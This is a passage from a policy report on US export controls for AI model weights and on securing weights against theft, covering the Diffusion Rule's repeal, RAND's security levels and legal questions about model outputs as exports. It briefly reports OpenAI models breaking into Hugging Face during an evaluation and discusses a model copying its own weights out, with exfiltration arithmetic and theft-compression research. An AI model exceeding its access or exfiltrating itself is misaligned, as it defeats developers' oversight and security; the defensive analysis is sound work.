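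This would have achieved part of what the unfinished cloud regulation was meant to do. But a provider would have had to know where its customer's parent company was based and roughly how large the training run would be, and BIS had no final rule requiring providers to collect that information.

#### Security conditions for data centres

The rule's security conditions were far more detailed than anything in Biden's 2023 order. They applied to foreign data centres storing controlled weights without a licence, and to operators seeking advance BIS approval as trusted buyers of chips. The data centres had to meet federal security standards for highly sensitive cloud systems, and an independent assessor had to certify this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Operators needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time.

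Operators had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. They also had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights and limit how much data could pass through it. If an attacker could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow, well-defined API.

The six-month test is demanding because a thief could copy a model's weights slowly. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes. Copying it in six months would require only about 50 kilobytes per second, far less than many home internet connections can carry. To meet the test, operators would probably have had to put almost every useful interface to a large model behind a narrow API.

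Operators also had to screen anyone with unescorted access to a data centre. They were supposed to exclude people on US sanctions lists and people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country. Former employees of private companies from those countries needed extra vetting. Operators also had to run a programme to detect insider threats.

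An American developer that kept its weights in the United States was not exporting them, so the licensing rules put no security conditions on the domestic copy. In 2025, the leading US laboratories held many of the weights most worth stealing.

### Arguments for and against the rule

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while giving companies and countries that accepted security measures access to American models and chips. The control on weights supported the older controls on chips, because without it an American company could lawfully have sent a finished model to a rival barred from buying the chips needed to train one. Foreign companies also had a reason to secure their data centres, because good security gave them easier access to chips and weights.

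The treatment of allies drew strong objections. The list of favoured partners left out NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, as well as Israel, Singapore and Switzerland. It also divided the European Union, whose members otherwise trade freely with one another. Most countries outside the list could each import chips with a total processing power of up to 790 million units on BIS's scale between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. BIS could double the cap for a government that gave suitable assurances. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and from US partners and allies over the rule's effects.

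Using training compute to measure danger was also controversial. Its main advantage is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, and officials can compare the figure with the developer's known supply of chips. Dangerous abilities, by contrast, may become clear only after someone tests the finished model. But developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute, and they can distil a large model into a smaller one that needs much less training.

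DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, performed close to leading American models of the time, although its training compute was roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. The model uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. BIS could not have controlled the model anyway, because DeepSeek published the weights, but an American company could have trained a similar closed model and exported it without a licence.

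An approved data-centre operator had to report on its chips twice a year, keep records for five years and make them available to BIS. An approved American operator had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the favoured group. Chip exporters had to submit purchase orders with their licence applications and calculate the total processing power of each shipment.

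Most of these costs came from the chip provisions. The control on weights would probably have cost developers much less, because most of their foreign sales were API access. It would have most affected developers that wanted to run their models in data centres owned by local companies outside the favoured group. BIS could have kept the control on weights and dropped the national chip caps, but the Trump administration rejected the whole framework.

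### From non-enforcement to repeal

On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, Commerce said in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. It called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and promised a replacement.

The rule's legal status was less clear. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, notes in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that Commerce had published two versions of the press release, one describing the rescission as "announced" and the other as "initiated". Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun rescinding the rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations until that process was complete.

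BIS tried to complete the process on February 26, 2026, when it sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House budget office, which reviews major regulations before agencies publish them. BIS withdrew the rule about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The blog also quotes an official spring 2025 agenda in which BIS planned to rescind only "portions" of the Diffusion Rule's changes and issue a more streamlined framework.

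#### The GAO decision

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO whether Commerce's press release was itself a rule. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress and GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use special procedures to disapprove it. Commerce had not sent the press release to Congress or GAO.

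Commerce argued that the announcement was only the first step toward a new regulation and merely told the public how the department would use its enforcement discretion. In decision B-337935 of May 12, 2026, GAO agreed in part, finding that Commerce had not taken the formal steps needed to repeal the Diffusion Rule, so there was no final repeal for Congress to review.

But GAO decided that the policy of non-enforcement was a rule, because it applied to every company covered by the Diffusion Rule and concerned future conduct. Commerce had not presented it as a draft or asked for comments, so GAO treated it as final. The Act exempts rules about an agency's internal procedures if they do not substantially affect outsiders. GAO found that this one did, because it suspended licensing and reporting duties that companies would otherwise have had. GAO compared the announcement with a January 2026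 case in which a credit union regulator used a press statement to drop a reporting requirement.

The decision had little practical effect. GAO cannot force an agency to enforce a regulation or send a document to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, BIS still had not submitted the announcement after the decision or indicated whether it would. Congress could have tried to disapprove the non-enforcement policy, but it would have needed the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

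As a result, 4E091 was still formally in the regulations in June 2026, when Commerce sent Anthropic the Fable directive. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) confirms that BIS had not formally repealed the Diffusion Rule by mid-2026.

#### The repeal of November 2026

BIS completed the repeal on November 19, 2026, in a regulation mainly about remote access to advanced chips. The official notice, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), formally rescinds "the regulations implementing the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule" and adds that BIS never enforced them. The notice lists part 774 of the export regulations, which contains the Commerce Control List, among the parts it amends.

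The notice's summary does not mention 4E091, the entry for model weights, by number, but Morrison Foerster confirms that BIS deleted it, along with several of the Diffusion Rule's licence exceptions. BIS did not replace the entry. It kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the provision that applies US export rules to advanced foreign-made chips anywhere in the world.

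## Protecting weights against theft, 2024 to 2026

The Diffusion Rule's security conditions did not apply to the weights that American developers kept in the United States, and Order 14110 had only required developers to describe their defences. Developers have therefore mostly set their own security standards. Most arguments about whether those standards are good enough use a scale of five security levels that RAND published in 2024.

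### RAND's five security levels

To build the scale, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing staff and armed break-ins, and asked the experts how likely different attackers were to succeed with each. A system's level depends on the strongest class of attacker it can probably stop. Each level includes all the security measures from the levels below it.

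| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encryption in storage and transit, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted access to weights, software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
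| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, highly trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but much less about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Little public evidence exists to settle this, because states keep their successful operations secret. A company could therefore adopt every SL4 measure and still lose its weights to the attackers SL4 is supposed to stop.

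Strong security in one area doesn't make up for weak security in another. A well-defended network is little help if there is a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server.

### How the main measures work

The simplest measure is to keep fewer copies and give fewer people access to them. Most researchers don't need to read the weights file, because they can send requests to software that runs or adjusts the model and returns only the result. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with authorised access to the low tens, but others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

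#### Limits on outgoing data

Operators can also limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights. The time needed to copy a file is simply:

time = file size ÷ transfer rate

A one-terabyte file of model weights contains 8 × 10^12 bits. Copying it over a connection that carries one gigabit (10^9 bits) per second takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If the operator caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabytes per second, copying the same file takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The cap does not prevent the theft, but it gives security staff about an extra day to notice the traffic and cut the connection.

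A lower cap gives them more time but can interfere with legitimate use. A token of text is about four bytes, so a cap of 10 megabytes per second allows about 2.5 million tokens per second. Meeting the Diffusion Rule's six-month test for a terabyte would require a cap of about 63 kilobytes per second, enough for only about 300 users receiving answers at 50 tokens per second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would barely affect customers, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt the service.

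Attackers can also compress the weights so there is less data to move. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) finds that compression designed for theft can significantly shorten the transfer time, so the 28-hour figure is optimistic for defenders. It also considers several defences, including making weights harder to compress and adding watermarks that help investigators trace a stolen copy.

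A thief who controls a server could also disguise stolen data as ordinary model output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether outputs came from the model, so that a covert theft would take days or even years instead of minutes or hours.

#### Confidential computing

A server normally has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so an attacker who takes over the server may be able to read them. With confidential computing, the processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the server cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a promising next step, but in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for large-scale use.

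Hardware protection for AI chips still had gaps in 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for some of their protection, and that commercial designs do not cover physical attacks on the hardware. The draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that includes security staff from leading AI developers. It urges developers to approach chip makers early, because new hardware security features take years to design.

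#### Staff vetting and isolated networks

The draft standard sorts staff into five tiers by what they can access. People in the top tiers undergo interviews, reference checks and close monitoring, and accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Two people must approve critical operations on the weights. The task force calls this the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, but isn't sure it would be enough against a leading state.

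For the most sensitive models, the task force proposes a network with no connection to the outside world. Weights would be kept within it in even more restricted enclaves, each in a single facility, with a physical limit on outgoing data. Staff would have to carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted storage devices. The task force acknowledges that this could make it impossible to train one model across several data centres.

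An isolated network also cannot serve customers over the internet. RAND exempted models in commercial use from complete isolation at SL5 and called for more research on how to protect them. The task force's main concern is a developer that uses AI to do most of its research, since such a model could be worth more inside the company than as a product.

### How well developers protect their weights

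On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

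But Anthropic had already admitted much the same weakness. In an August 2026 risk report, it said that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers using new chains of zero-days (software flaws unknown to the vendor). It also said that no frontier developer, itself included, had good enough security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Neither side claims that the companies could reliably stop a capable state, so the dispute is about whether they fully meet SL3.

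Developers' published safety frameworks have been uneven. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it introduced stricter security measures, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, though DeepMind recommended stronger security for models that could speed up AI research. Nevo also found no concrete security commitments in OpenAI's framework, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some other developers had made no public security commitments at all.

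Companies have recently tightened physical and personnel security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for internal threats, and told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there. Meta keeps its most advanced AI laboratory in a building that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

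The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. The earlier leaks of Meta and Mistral models came from people outside the companies who had received copies legitimately. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence of good security, because state hackers often go undetected for years.

### AI systems as attackers

RAND's security levels depend partly on how much skill and money different attackers have, and AI is making some of that skill much cheaper to obtain. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI systems could break into a hardened test network by themselves and at low cost.

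Simulated networks are easier targets than well-defended real ones. AISI notes that its simulated networks have lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts, while a real developer has security staff who can respond to alarms. But if each attempt is inexpensive, an attacker can make many, and defenders have to stop them all.

Progress has also been faster than AISI expected. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80 percent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

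Safeguards on commercial models may keep many criminals from using them this way, but open-weight models offer a way around those safeguards. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber ability, and that the gap had since narrowed. It warned that this did not show how soon open-weight models would match the latest jumps in ability.

Hackers tied to China are suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to get into several US government systems, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks, according to a New York Times report relayed by AsiaOne (*China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026). If the report is correct, models that developers hand over for official review may not be any safer on government networks than on the companies' own.

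A developer's own model could also be the attacker. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts how OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. The SL5 Task Force treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider threat. It thinks defences against states would also help against this, but its first draft has no measures specific to the risk.

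Some security experts doubt that AI gives attackers a lasting advantage. Those quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) argue that established security controls can largely contain the threat. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. Nevo worries that defenders will adopt new tools more slowly than attackers because they have to test each change and get it approved. For weights, the safest response is probably to rely more on physical limits, which still work if an attacker finds an unexpected software flaw.

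### What the highest level would cost

In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. It is designing defenses against an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's existing spying infrastructure. It wants developers to prepare early enough to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding they need it.

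Nevo proposes a national programme lasting two to three years. The government would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible, then build small pilot sites that could run models but not train them. These sites could also store a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered after training that it was unusually dangerous. Full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and private partners would help operate them, as they do at the Energy Department's national laboratories.

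Tens of billions of dollars is a large sum for a security programme, but it is less than the roughly $220 billion that Amazon alone plans to spend on capital projects in 2026. Time may be scarcer than money, because secure buildings and chips take years to design and build. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that on the current path SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research.

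### Federal advice and assistance

Most of what the executive branch has done about weight security does not bind developers. President Biden's national security memorandum of October 24, 2024 made it US policy to protect the AI industry from foreign spies. Biden directed agencies to review intelligence priorities and identify where foreign governments could disrupt or compromise the AI supply chain. These instructions did not require developers to change anything.

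President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 similarly called on the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to help developers protect their work from hackers and insiders. It also recommended new technical standards for high-security data centres used by the military and intelligence agencies. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 later gave agencies a similar task.

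In April 2024 the NSA's AI Security Center and its partners advised organisations that run AI systems to isolate stored weights and harden the interfaces used to access them. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them. That work made the product safer but did not test whether a state could steal the weights.

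In October 2023 the heads of the security services of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also warned, in a joint appearance at Stanford, about Chinese theft of technology, including AI. More recently, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned about distillation (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Better protection of weights would not stop distillation.

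Nevo argues that the government could offer much more. He wants the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command to attack important AI systems in quarterly exercises, using zero-days and physical intrusion, which commercial testers cannot fully imitate. He also wants faster security clearances for key staff so that agencies can share classified warnings with them. The executive branch could do much of this under existing powers, but developers would have to trust the government with detailed knowledge of their weaknesses.

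### Conditions on land and contracts

The government has more power over a company that wants something from it. On January 14, 2025, Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which directed the Pentagon and the Energy Department to find federal sites for private AI data centres. Companies that leased the sites would have had to follow standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including security for any model weights stored there.

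Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, the day he released the Action Plan, and replaced it with one aimed at speeding up permits for data centres, which could still use federal land. Biden's conditions had been in place for only six months, too short for anyone to build a data centre under them. They would also have applied only to companies that chose to build on federal land.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, provides a stronger basis. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, including weights, source code and training methods. The framework must address insider threats, supply-chain weaknesses, tampering and theft, with stricter requirements for the systems that state hackers would most want. The Pentagon must then write the requirements into its procurement rules. Because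 Congress ordered the framework, a new president could not simply revoke it, although the Pentagon has considerable freedom to decide how strict it is.

Many Pentagon suppliers already had to meet a NIST security standard, which RAND includes in its SL3 measures. But that standard protects sensitive government information that suppliers hold, and a developer's own weights would not normally count as such information. Section 1513 partly closes this gap.

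The new requirements still apply only through contracts. A developer might protect the model it sells to the Pentagon while keeping a more capable, unreleased model under weaker security. A company that does no business with the Pentagon, or that the Pentagon has excluded, can ignore the rules. The supply-chain designation that the Pentagon gave Anthropic in February 2026 therefore makes it harder to use procurement to improve that company's security.

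### Prosecution

The clearest prosecution so far is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. From May 2022 he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that connects thousands of them into a supercomputer. Google discovered the uploads only after he resigned in December 2023, when it learned that he had presented his own start-up to investors in Beijing.

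In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The maximum sentences are 10 years for each theft count and 15 for each espionage count. Economic espionage is harder to prove because prosecutors must show that the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or its agents, or knew that it would.

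The case shows that existing law can punish an insider who takes AI secrets, but the verdict came more than three and a half years after the first upload. The files did not include the weights of a frontier model, which a thief could have running abroad within days, long before an arrest. Trade-secret law also protects only information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, so weak security could make prosecution harder.

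Presidents can also pardon people convicted of stealing trade secrets. Anthony Levandowski, another former Google engineer, was sentenced to 18 months in prison in 2020 for stealing a trade secret about self-driving cars. Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

Prosecutors may use other laws if they catch a suspect early. In October 2026 the Justice Department charged an OpenAI engineer with trying to intercept private conversations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that he hid a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI staff found the device about two days after it was installed. The court has not established what the recorder captured or whether a foreign government was involved, and the engineer is presumed innocent.

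### Whether to require minimum security

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, argues that developers could do much more to protect their models and that the government should require it. Nevo gives two reasons why the market is unlikely to produce enough security. A developer bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or tampers with its model, and one that spends heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. A common minimum security standard would put the same burden on all developers.

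Cost is one objection. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the *Financial Times* report, notes that stronger security could be very expensive for the companies. Large developers can probably afford SL3, but small companies could find it much harder to meet. The government could limit the burden by applying the requirements only to the most capable models, but it would need a better test of capability than training compute.

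Developers also worry about speed, because researchers work more slowly if they need a second person's approval, cannot use ordinary software or have to carry data between buildings. If the rules slowed American laboratories enough, foreign rivals might catch up without stealing anything. Nevo proposes developing the tools and facilities now but deciding later when to require them. This would avoid much of the early disruption, but if a developer waits for clear evidence of danger, someone may already have copied the weights.

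The hardest personnel question is how to treat foreign staff. The think tank MacroPolo traced authors at a leading AI conference in 2022 and found that about 38 percent of the top researchers at US institutions had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than had earned them in the United States. Government clearances normally require US citizenship, so a rule that copied the clearance system would exclude many of the people who build the models, and some of them might take their expertise to foreign competitors.

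Companies also have limited freedom to screen people on their own. Federal employment law generally bars them from rejecting someone because of national origin, except for jobs that require a federal security clearance. Nevo suggests changing employment law for sensitive AI jobs and points to the nuclear industry, where federal rules already require background checks. A narrower rule could cover only the few people who can copy weights or change the systems that protect them. Other researchers could still work through restricted interfaces, whatever their nationality.

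The executive branch could impose stricter vetting through contracts, but no statute clearly authorizes it to set security standards for every developer's weights inside the United States. A general requirement would therefore be much less open to legal challenge if Congress passed it.

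## Whether a model's answers count as exports

A developer that fully protects its model's weights still sends the model's answers to users abroad. Whether US export law covers those answers depends on rules that officials wrote for blueprints, manuals and software. Commerce first applied those rules to a deployed model in June 2026. Before then, it was fairly clear that sending weights abroad was an export and that using a program on someone else's server was not. An individual answer could be an export if it contained controlled information, but no agency had explained how developers should comply.

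### The main definitions

The EAR cover goods, software and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. This information can take any form, including a drawing, a formula or a spoken explanation.

Controls on technology often apply only to information that is "required", meaning "peculiarly responsible" for reaching a controlled level of performance. In the regulations' example, BIS controls a product only if it runs at 400 megahertz or faster. Methods A, B and C are enough to make a 399-megahertz version, but reaching 400 also takes methods D and E. Only D and E are "required", so a manufacturer could explain the other three methods without triggering the control.

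According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is a "deemed export", which BIS treats as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

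A "release" happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when someone shares technology or source code with a foreign person in conversation or in writing. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" is not one because it reveals nothing. The State Department took the same position on defence data that September, which Law360 (2016) described as a significant change in the department's long-standing view. For example, if a foreign engineer has the password to a folder of radar designs, no release happens until she opens a file.

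The deemed-export rule covers source code but not machine-readable object code. A company can therefore let a foreign employee in California run a compiled program without making a deemed export. Sending the same program to her in Brazil is an ordinary export.

The ITAR's equivalent of "technology" is "technical data" about listed defence items. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, notes that basic marketing information and general system descriptions do not count as technical data. Both sets of rules classify information by its content, so it makes no difference whether an engineer or an AI model wrote it.

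### Published information

The EAR do not control most "published" information, meaning information made available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Information on a public website, in an open library or in a subscription that anyone can buy would count. The EAR also exempt patents, university courses and the results of basic research that scientists are free to publish.

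The ITAR's "public domain" exemption is narrower than its EAR counterpart because it depends on specific channels, such as bookstores, public libraries and university research. Information from an ordinary website can therefore be uncontrolled under the EAR but still count as technical data under the ITAR.

Publishing something does not always free it from export controls. BIS still controls some published encryption software, and files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a gun. BIS could try to write a similar exception for the published weights of a dangerous model, but it would probably face the same free-speech objections that the encryption rules did.

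### What BIS said about cloud computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out its view of remote computing in three advisory opinions. In the first, BIS (2009) reasoned that companies renting out computing power export nothing, because they send the user no goods, software or technology. Providers therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. However, sending the user controlled software or non-public technical instructions would be an export.

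BIS also pointed out that some services need a licence even if nothing is exported. In 2009 these included any service that a US person knows will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or help certain countries build missiles. Knowing includes being aware that this is highly likely. The rules now also cover nuclear weapons and some work for foreign military intelligence. If an AI developer learned that a customer was using its API to design a nerve agent, it would probably need a licence to keep serving that customer, whether or not the answers were exports.

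In 2011 BIS said that cloud providers did not need deemed-export licences for their foreign IT administrators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013). Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) called the earlier opinion's logic "a bit at odds" with normal export principles.

The third opinion is the closest to AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) dealt with foreign customers who send data to a program on a US server and receive the result without downloading the program. BIS concluded that this involves no export of software. Some foreign government agencies could therefore use restricted encryption software on a US server without a licence, even though they might have needed one to download it.

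But BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context". It did not elaborate, but the result that the server sends back, which for a language model is its answer, could contain controlled information.

Advisory opinions offer limited protection because they bind only BIS, and only on the facts the inquirer described. Even so, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that companies relied widely on all three opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

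### Weights, answers and access

The government could try to control a model's weights, particular answers or any use of the running model. Export law fits weights best, because a developer that sends a weights file to a foreign data centre is transmitting an item out of the country, just as if it had sent a program or blueprints. BIS still needs a reason to require a licence, such as an entry on the Commerce Control List. The only entry written for weights was in the Diffusion Rule, which BIS was not enforcing.

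It is less clear what kind of item weights are. Showing them to a foreign employee in the United States is a deemed export if they are technology, but not if they are more like object code. The Diffusion Rule classified them as technology. The general definition of technology mentions "models", but Mayer Brown traces that wording to at least 1996, long before today's AI models.

Particular answers also fit the definitions fairly well. A user who reads an answer has clearly received the information in it, so there is no need to argue about potential access. Harvard Law Review credits this theory to law professor Alan Rozenshtein. But the theory covers only answers that contain controlled information, and most do not. It would be a weak basis for restricting a whole model over answers nobody has requested yet.

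Access to a running model is the hardest case to treat as an export. The user never sees the weights, and BIS said in 2014 that using a program on a server was not an export of software. Commerce could respond that a user can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, from which a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code. BIS does not treat giving someone object code as a release of the source code, so it would need to explain why access to a model is different.

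A December 2024 rule may give Commerce a better argument. BIS now puts software licence keys under the same controls as the software they unlock, and officials could argue that an API key serves the same purpose. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the 2014 opinion, though, because the foreign agencies in that opinion also needed some way to log in.

### Testing whether models produce controlled data

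A test by the Law Reform Institute suggests that answers containing controlled data are already a problem. When asked plain questions without jailbreaks, models from four US developers each gave probably controlled defence data in at least one category. The institute assessed the answers with an ITAR specialist who had helped the State Department decide which items fall under its rules.

The result is evidence that ordinary safeguards did not reliably stop such answers. But the test did not measure how often models produce controlled data or whether the data were correct. The institute also withheld the categories from its account in Just Security to avoid helping people get around the rules, so outsiders cannot check the specialist's judgement. The State Department has not ruled on the answers.

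Jailbreaks might have produced more, but an answer can meet the legal definition of technical data without telling a foreign weapons programme anything new.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer in Iran uses a false location to open an account with a US developer and asks its model to solve a problem in a missile guidance system. The model returns new design data controlled under the ITAR. The answer travels from a server in Virginia to Iran, so it is an ordinary export and the deemed-export rule does not apply. If the server were in Ireland, the answer would not be sent from the United States, and the government would need another basis for jurisdiction, such as the data's US origin.

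#### Who the exporter is

The engineer is the recipient, so he cannot sensibly be the exporter too. Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority to determine and control the sending of an item. The ITAR do not define the term, but they generally treat the exporter as the party that controls the transfer and must get permission for it. Just Security argues that the developer fits this role best, because it decides who can use the model and what safeguards to apply.

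The developer could cite BIS's 2009 cloud opinion in its defence. BIS said that a provider is not normally the exporter of data a customer produces on the provider's computers, because the customer gets the main benefit. A customer outside the United States cannot be the exporter either, so in some cases there may be no exporter.

That defence is probably weak for an AI developer. The 2009 inquirer had told BIS that cloud providers could not see what their customers were running. An AI developer trains the model that writes the answers and can usually monitor and filter them, so it is much more involved in producing the data than a company that only rents out computers.

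#### Whether the answer was published

Training a model entirely on public documents does not put all its answers in the public domain. Information that the model only repeats from a library book is in the public domain, but a model can also combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has published, or work out something new.

The developer might also argue that the exemption for published software applies because anyone can subscribe to the model. According to Harvard Law Review, this defence is plausible for a widely available model. It is less convincing for a particular answer, which the model writes for and sends to only one person. A developer that refuses customers in some countries would also struggle to show that its subscriptions are available without restriction.

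#### Why strict liability matters

Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government does not have to prove that the developer knew about the answer or meant to send it. Neither the engineer's false location nor a jailbreak would automatically excuse the developer. In a criminal case, however, prosecutors have to prove that the violation was wilful.

Civil fines under the ITAR can exceed $1 million per violation, so a developer whose model gives thousands of controlled answers could in theory face enormous penalties. The agencies can choose whether to bring a case, and they are usually more lenient with companies that report their own violations. But a developer cannot be very confident of leniency when neither agency has explained what it expects.

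### Why developers cannot classify answers in real time

A specialist may need hours to decide whether a single piece of technical information is controlled. The decision can depend on small details, as with a product that becomes controlled at 400 megahertz. The specialist also has to check whether the information is already public.

The developer then needs to know the user's citizenship and location. In an example from Just Security, a company could send information to a Canadian in Canada without a licence, but giving the same information to a South African in the United States might be a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia might be prohibited altogether. Users can hide their location and lie about their citizenship, and someone trying to get weapons data has good reason to do both.

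Automated filters can help, but at high volume even an accurate filter makes many mistakes. Suppose a service gives a billion answers a day, and one in a million contains controlled data. A filter that correctly judges 99 percent of both controlled and harmless answers would miss 10 of the 1,000 controlled ones and block about 10 million harmless ones. Under strict liability, each of the 10 missed answers could still be a violation.

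Developers could instead block every question about aerospace, advanced manufacturing and other controlled fields, but this would make their models much less useful to students, researchers and ordinary companies. Blocking these questions might also protect little if foreign models answer them. BIS can relax a control when foreign suppliers offer a comparable item, but it considers each item separately. That process works poorly for a model that can write about thousands of controlled items.

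The Law Reform Institute wants the agencies to concentrate on the most sensitive technologies and accept that no filter is perfect. This seems more realistic than expecting developers to classify everything. A developer could, for example, screen carefully for missile guidance and apply lighter checks to common industrial equipment. The agencies would have to say publicly which subjects matter most and what level of protection is enough.

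### Controls on a developer's own staff

Developers have a similar problem inside their own offices. Staff often use models before the developer has added all the safeguards, and those models may be more capable than the public versions. If a foreign researcher in San Francisco gets controlled data from one of these models, the developer may have made a deemed export without sending anything abroad.

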